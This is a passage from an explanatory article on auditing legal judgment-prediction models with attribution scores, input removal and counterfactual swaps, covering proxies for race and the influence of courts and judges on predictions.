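| Original classifier | 62.3 |
| New classifier trained only on the 200 phrases | 56.1 |
| Original classifier, phrases masked in the test cases | 60.9 |
| New classifier trained without the phrases | 61.6 |

The 200 phrases contain enough information to predict many outcomes, but the original classifier lost only 1.4 points without them. Watson and colleagues interpret this drop as evidence that the classifier relied on the phrases. With 1,128 test claims, a drop that small could be partly due to chance, and it is much smaller than the 30-point drop for paragraph numbers in the Strasbourg data.

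The list of phrases is also uncertain. On a sample of 30 phrases, the language model's labels for which ones revealed the outcome matched a law professor's only 53 per cent of the time. One phrase on the list, "unauthorised deduction from", may simply describe the type of claim.

When the suspected word is a name, the analyst can replace it with another name instead of removing it. *Towards Explainability and Fairness in Swiss Judgement Prediction* replaced the lower court's name with the names of other courts in appeals to Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court. The name took up about 7 words of a 350-word text on average, but changing it flipped some predictions. Since the facts stayed the same, these flips are direct evidence that the classifier used the name.

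IG is useful for choosing what to test. An analyst could average its scores over thousands of cases, give the highest-scoring words to several lawyers, and then insert, replace or delete the words that the lawyers consider legally irrelevant. If changing a word shifts the logit repeatedly while the legally relevant facts stay the same, the classifier uses that word as a shortcut, even if IG ranked it low. If the logit does not move, other words may carry the same signal. For example, deleting "represented" from an inadmissible case may change nothing while "lawyer" and "practising" remain in the sentence, so the analyst should also test the case with the whole sentence removed.

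## Testing whether legal factors outweigh demographic ones

An auditor who finds that a classifier uses one improper word still does not know how much improper influences matter overall. The auditor may also want to know whether the facts that the law allows a judge to weigh affect the predictions more than race, gender or age do. *From Arraignment to Resolution*, by Kory Rosen and Aron Culotta, concludes that they do in a model of criminal proceedings. It uses IG, input removal and counterfactual swaps, so it shows what each kind of evidence can contribute.

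The data are 2,533 criminal cases from a mid-sized American city, with 19,459 proceedings in total. Each case is a sequence of proceedings, such as a first appearance, a bond hearing and a plea. A transformer predicts which of 20 outcomes the next proceeding will produce, for example "bond set", "probable cause found" or "sentence including jail time". Its inputs are the court clerk's notes and structured data, including the defendant's race, gender and age, the current charges, the number of earlier cases and their charges, and the section of the court. A BERT model whose weights stay fixed during training turns each set of notes into a vector of 768 numbers.

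The model's micro-F1, which pools all the outcomes, is 0.5715, compared with 0.1812 for guessing according to how common each outcome is. Both figures rely on the true number of outcomes at each proceeding, which nobody would know in advance. Without that number, the model scores 0.52 to 0.53. Rosen and Culotta intend the model for studying how a court behaves and oppose using it to decide cases.

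### Comparing groups of different sizes

IG gave the clerk's notes an average score of 110.66, the current charges 41.97, the prior charges 18.77 and the demographic data 3.60. But the notes enter the model as 768 numbers and the demographic data as 32, which Rosen and Culotta acknowledge makes the raw scores hard to compare. They do not adjust for size, but their figures are enough to calculate two simple adjustments. The table leaves out the date, whose size depends on the years in the training data.

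| Input group | Numbers in group | Raw IG score | Divided by size | Divided by square root of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk's notes | 768 | 110.66 | 0.14 | 3.99 |
| Current charges | 192 | 41.97 | 0.22 | 3.03 |
| Prior charges | 192 | 18.77 | 0.10 | 1.35 |
| Previous outcomes | 96 | 9.55 | 0.10 | 0.97 |
| Court section | 32 | 4.05 | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| Demographics | 32 | 3.60 | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| Total bond | 9 | 1.19 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
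| Original bond | 9 | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Type of court | 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Number of prior cases | 1 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

Dividing by size moves the notes from first place to fourth, behind the current charges. The number of prior cases rises from last to second, and demographics move slightly ahead of prior charges. Dividing by the square root of size keeps the notes first and leaves demographics well below both groups of charges.

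The right adjustment depends on how the analyst combined the scores within each group. Rosen and Culotta do not say how they did this, which baseline they used, or whether they explained the logit or the probability. Their average scores for all eleven groups add up to about 192. Signed IG scores for one prediction add up to the change in the output from the baseline, and a change of 192 is impossible for a probability and implausible for a logit. The published figures are therefore probably sums of absolute values or totals over many predictions.

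Summing absolute values favors large groups, just as it favors long paragraphs, because positive and negative attributions can't cancel. If the attributions in a group of d numbers have equal sizes and random signs, the group's typical net contribution is the absolute sum divided by √d. The last column estimates each group's net contribution under that assumption. The column before it gives the average per number, which is of little interest when each number is one of 768 in a BERT vector.

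It would be better to avoid the assumption by adding up the signed attributions within each group for each prediction, taking the absolute value of that total, and then averaging over predictions. The totals need no correction for group size because each one is the group's share of the change in the output.

Rosen and Culotta also report z-scores, but these do not remove the advantage of large groups. For each outcome, they subtract the average score of the eleven groups and divide by the standard deviation. Every group gets the same adjustment, so the order stays the same. The average z-score is 2.90 for the notes, 0.77 for the current charges, −0.44 for demographics and −0.54 for the number of prior cases.

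The other z-scores compare each group with itself across outcomes, so a group's size matters less. Demographics score highest for guilty pleas and lowest for pleas of not guilty, but the charges follow the same pattern. For each of the 14 outcomes with published IG scores, the score for demographics is between 7 and 10 per cent of the score for current charges. The model may weigh the two groups in a similar proportion each time, or the ratio may come partly from the network's design. Repeating the calculation on a copy of the model with random weights would help to distinguish these explanations.

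#### One score for all the clerk's notes

IG traces the prediction back only as far as the BERT vector here, so the 110.66 cannot show which words mattered. The model might use a description of the offense, the type of hearing scheduled next or a person's name, since the notes name victims and witnesses. Treating the whole group as legally relevant content assumes part of what the audit is supposed to test.

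To score individual words, an analyst would have to run BERT as part of the model and apply IG to its token embeddings. Some of the highest-scoring words might be procedural. For example, a note scheduling a plea hearing would help predict a plea but contain no information about the strength of the case.

### Removing inputs

Removing the clerk's notes lowers micro-F1 from 0.5715 to 0.5335, a drop of 0.0380. Removing the demographic data lowers it to 0.5682, a drop of 0.0033, which is less than a tenth as large. This smaller drop may be due to chance, since it is well below the standard deviations of about 0.014 across the five rounds of testing.

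The notes seem less important when measured by removal than by IG. They receive 57 per cent of the total IG score, but the model keeps about 90 per cent of its advantage over guessing without them. Both results can be right, because the effect of removing an input also depends on how well the remaining inputs can compensate for its loss.

Removing the previous proceeding's outcomes lowers the model's performance by only 0.0026 when it still has the notes, but by 0.0239 when it does not. Rosen and Culotta extracted the outcomes from the notes by searching for set phrases, so the two inputs contain much of the same information.

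The small drop for demographics could have a similar cause. If the notes, the charges and the court section together reveal something about race, a model without the race field can use them instead. Rosen and Culotta do not report removing demographics together with another input. They also do not report removing the charges or the prior record, so their tests compare demographics with the notes but not with these legal factors.

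F1 can also stay nearly the same while many predictions change. Suppose adding the demographic data changes 200 predictions, correcting 105 and making 95 wrong. The net gain is only 10 correct predictions. An auditor concerned with unequal treatment should therefore count the changed predictions as well as measure the change in F1.

### Swapping one attribute

In Rosen and Culotta's counterfactual tests, swapping the number of prior cases shifted the predicted probabilities by an average of 0.0032, compared with 0.0017 for age and 0.0009 for race. The race comparison covers Black, White and Hispanic defendants, the three largest groups in the data.

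This is the paper's most direct evidence that a legal factor matters more than race, but the ratio of 3.6 to 1 depends on the sizes of the swaps. Going from 0 to 1 prior cases is a much smaller change than going from 0 to 20, and race has no such scale. An analyst could report the shift for each additional prior case and how many additional cases would have the same effect as changing the race field.

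Some swaps also describe impossible defendants, such as when the number of prior cases changes from 0 to 10 but the list of prior charges stays empty. Replacing the whole prior record with that of another defendant facing similar current charges would be more realistic.

The swaps and IG rank the number of prior cases differently. It has the lowest IG score of the eleven groups, about an eighth of the score for demographics, but the largest of the three swap effects. The baseline may explain part of this difference. If the baseline was zero, the IG score for prior cases was zero for every first-time defendant, even if adding a prior case would have changed the prediction.

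Rosen and Culotta describe the three kinds of evidence as consistent. The table shows which comparisons each one covers.

| Comparison with demographics | IG score | Drop in F1 on removal | Average shift on swapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk's notes | 110.66 vs 3.60 | 0.0380 vs 0.0033 | Not reported |
| Current charges | 41.97 vs 3.60 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Number of prior cases | 0.43 vs 3.60 | Not reported | 0.0032 vs 0.0017 (age) and 0.0009 (race) |

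Both IG and removal indicate that the notes matter more than the demographic data. Only IG compares demographics with the current charges, and its raw scores are biased toward the larger group. For the number of prior cases, the two available methods give opposite results. The evidence therefore supports the claim about the notes as a whole better than the broader claim about legally relevant content.

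### Race can affect a prediction without the race field

A proxy is an input that carries information about another attribute. According to *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026), proxies usually enter legal prediction indirectly, when models train on records that reflect past disparities and learn to link demographic cues in language to outcomes. A Verfassungsblog article on asylum decisions defines proxy discrimination as a practice that looks neutral but disproportionately harms members of a protected group.

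The prior record may act as a proxy for race. Suppose a model adds 0.5 to the logit for "bond not set" for each prior case and does not use race at all. If defendants in one group have four prior cases on average and those in another have two, prior cases raise the first group's average logit by 1.0 more than the second's. Swapping the race field would still leave the logit unchanged. The difference in prior cases may reflect a difference in conduct or heavier policing of the first group's neighborhoods, and an evaluator cannot tell which from the model's output.

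Swapping the race field therefore measures only its direct effect. *Bias, Consistency, and Partisanship in U.S. Asylum Cases* (2023) defines an outcome as counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. But that person might also have had different arrests, charges and clerk's notes. Rosen and Culotta acknowledge that a strict test needs a full causal account of how group membership affects these records, and that their swaps are a practical substitute.

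To look for proxies, an analyst could train a separate classifier to predict race from the text vectors and the prior record. If it succeeded, those inputs would contain information about race, but the outcome model might not use it. A more informative test would compare the outcome model's predictions for defendants of different races with the same charges and similar records. The analyst could also replace names and other demographic cues in the notes, then run the edited notes through BERT again.

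None of this shows whether the model is equally accurate for each group. Rosen and Culotta point out that their swaps measure sensitivity to inputs, and they leave comparing error rates by race, age and gender to future work. A model could respond very little to the race field on average and still make far more errors for Black defendants, for example because the clerk's notes on their cases were less complete.

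### What averages can hide

The average shift can be low even when the effect on a few decisions is large. Suppose that changing race shifts the probability of one outcome by 0.18 in a tenth of the proceedings and has no other effect. Averaged over all proceedings and 20 outcomes, the shift is 0.18 × 1/10 × 1/20 = 0.0009, the same as the reported figure. Nothing in the paper suggests that the effect is this concentrated, but the possibility can't be ruled out from the average alone.

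Results for single outcomes are more useful. In the swaps, the model gave Black defendants a higher probability of getting a public defender and of a finding of probable cause, and younger defendants a higher probability of ankle monitoring. A finding of probable cause allows a prosecution to continue, so even a modest effect of race on that finding could matter more than a larger effect on scheduling. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* likewise warns that overall scores can hide large disparities between labels, and measures fairness separately for each type of Convention article.

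A factor's legal relevance can also depend on the outcome being predicted. A judge may consider a prior record when setting bond or choosing a sentence, but it generally has little bearing on probable cause for the current charge. Age may matter for some sentencing decisions but be improper to consider in other decisions. An analyst should ask a lawyer to classify each factor for each outcome before adding up the attribution scores for "legal" and "demographic" inputs.

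The stage of the case also matters, because the model receives no notes, bond amounts or previous outcomes for the first prediction in each case. About one prediction in eight is a first prediction. The notes cannot outweigh demographics at that stage, so an analyst should report first predictions separately.

One of these early predictions also shows that a wrong prediction is not necessarily evidence of an improper influence. In a domestic abuse case, the model calculated a 0.995 probability of a stay-away order at the first appearance. The court did not issue one because, according to the clerk's note, nobody had given it the victim's information.

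The choice of cases also affects the averages. Rosen and Culotta included every case with one of the rarer outcomes and sampled the rest, so an average over their data is not an average over the court's normal caseload. The outcome labels are incomplete if the clerk used wording that the search phrases missed. A check of 100 entries found no wrong labels, but it could not show how many were missing. Clerks had also filed some notes under the wrong case.

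#### Differences between judges

A single model of a whole court could give race a low average score and hide differences between its judges. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separately modeled each of 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, using 22,361 bail decisions in total. Age was among the 15 most important features for all 21. A field recording whether the defendant was African American was in the top 15 for 12 of them, with an average rank of about 11.

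Manchanda and colleagues averaged their importance scores over 100 resampled versions of the data to avoid relying on one of many equally accurate models. But they first removed about 18 per cent of the cases, which none of their best simple models could predict, and deliberately fitted the remaining cases very closely. Their importance scores therefore describe the more predictable decisions. A high rank for race also does not show in which direction race affected the decision, or whether it stood in for facts missing from the data.

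### Courts and judges as inputs

The name of the lower court is neither a legal factor nor a demographic one, and it should not affect whether an appeal succeeds. *Towards Explainability and Fairness in Swiss Judgement Prediction* swapped lower-court names and measured rises and falls in the model's confidence separately. For the basic German model, the probability of approving the appeal fell by an average of 3.48 percentage points in cases where it fell, and rose by an average of 2.30 points in cases where it rose. If rises and falls were equally common, a signed average would be a fall of only 0.59 points.

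Across six model types and three languages, the average shifts ranged from 1.25 to 6.48 points. In each direction, between 0.1 and 4.9 per cent of the swaps reversed the prediction. These shifts are not comparable with the much smaller figure of 0.0009 for race in the American data, because the Swiss models predict a single yes-or-no outcome, while the American figure is an average over a range of outcomes, many of which race may not affect.

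A more accurate model was sometimes more sensitive to the court's name. Macro-F1 for Italian rose from 67.8 with the basic Italian model to 70.6 with one model trained on all three languages, but the average fall in probability after a swap also rose, from 1.6 to 6.1 points.

The German results come from 351 versions of only 27 judgments, so a few unusual judgments could have a large effect. A swapped-in court name may also clash with the rest of the text, for instance if the facts mention a town in another region. Swapping only between courts that hear the same kind of case would reduce this problem. Changing the place names along with the court would test the influence of the region as a whole.

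The judge's identity is harder to examine because French law forbids reusing judges' names to evaluate, compare or predict their professional practices, with penalties of up to five years in prison. In *The Judge Variable*, Zambrano (2025) replaced the names with pseudonyms and studied 18,937 French appeal rulings on where children should live after their parents separate. Zambrano trained one model for each of 13 judges and a general model on rulings by the remaining judges. The best single-judge model had an F1 score of 92.85, compared with 82.63 for the best general one.

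That comparison exaggerates the typical difference. With a random forest classifier, four of the 13 single-judge models scored below the general model in one run, and two did in another. Each single-judge model had only 62 to 165 test rulings, so the best of the 13 probably looks good partly by chance. The test cases also differed between models, and some judges' cases may be easier to predict. Zambrano tested the models on other judges' rulings and reports that the individual patterns did not transfer, which is better evidence that the judges decide differently.

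A judge's surname can reveal which country a case is against, because the judge elected for that country normally sits on the case. Zambrano describes an earlier experiment in which a model predicted 65 per cent of Strasbourg outcomes from the judges' surnames alone. The model may have learned which countries often lose rather than how individual judges vote.

Case assignment can also link judges to claimants' demographics. Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta (2025) analyzed more than 59,000 Canadian refugee decisions in *When Fairness Isn't Statistical*. According to Zambrano's account, legal explanations predicted the outcomes less well than the judge and the date did. In a subset with three judges who often granted asylum and three who rarely did, vulnerable claimants went disproportionately to the judges who rarely granted it. A model could therefore treat these claimants worse by using only the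 judge's identity, and swapping the claimants' own attributes would not reveal this disparity.

The American criminal data may contain a similar link. The court section has an IG score of 4.05, slightly above the 3.60 for demographics, and both groups consist of 32 numbers, so group size does not distort the comparison. The model receives the section only for proceedings in the early-stage court, which may lower the section's average score. An analyst could check whether defendants of different races go to different sections, then swap the section while keeping race, charges and record fixed. If the assignments differ by race and the swap changes the predictions, race can affect them through the section even when the race field has almost no effect.
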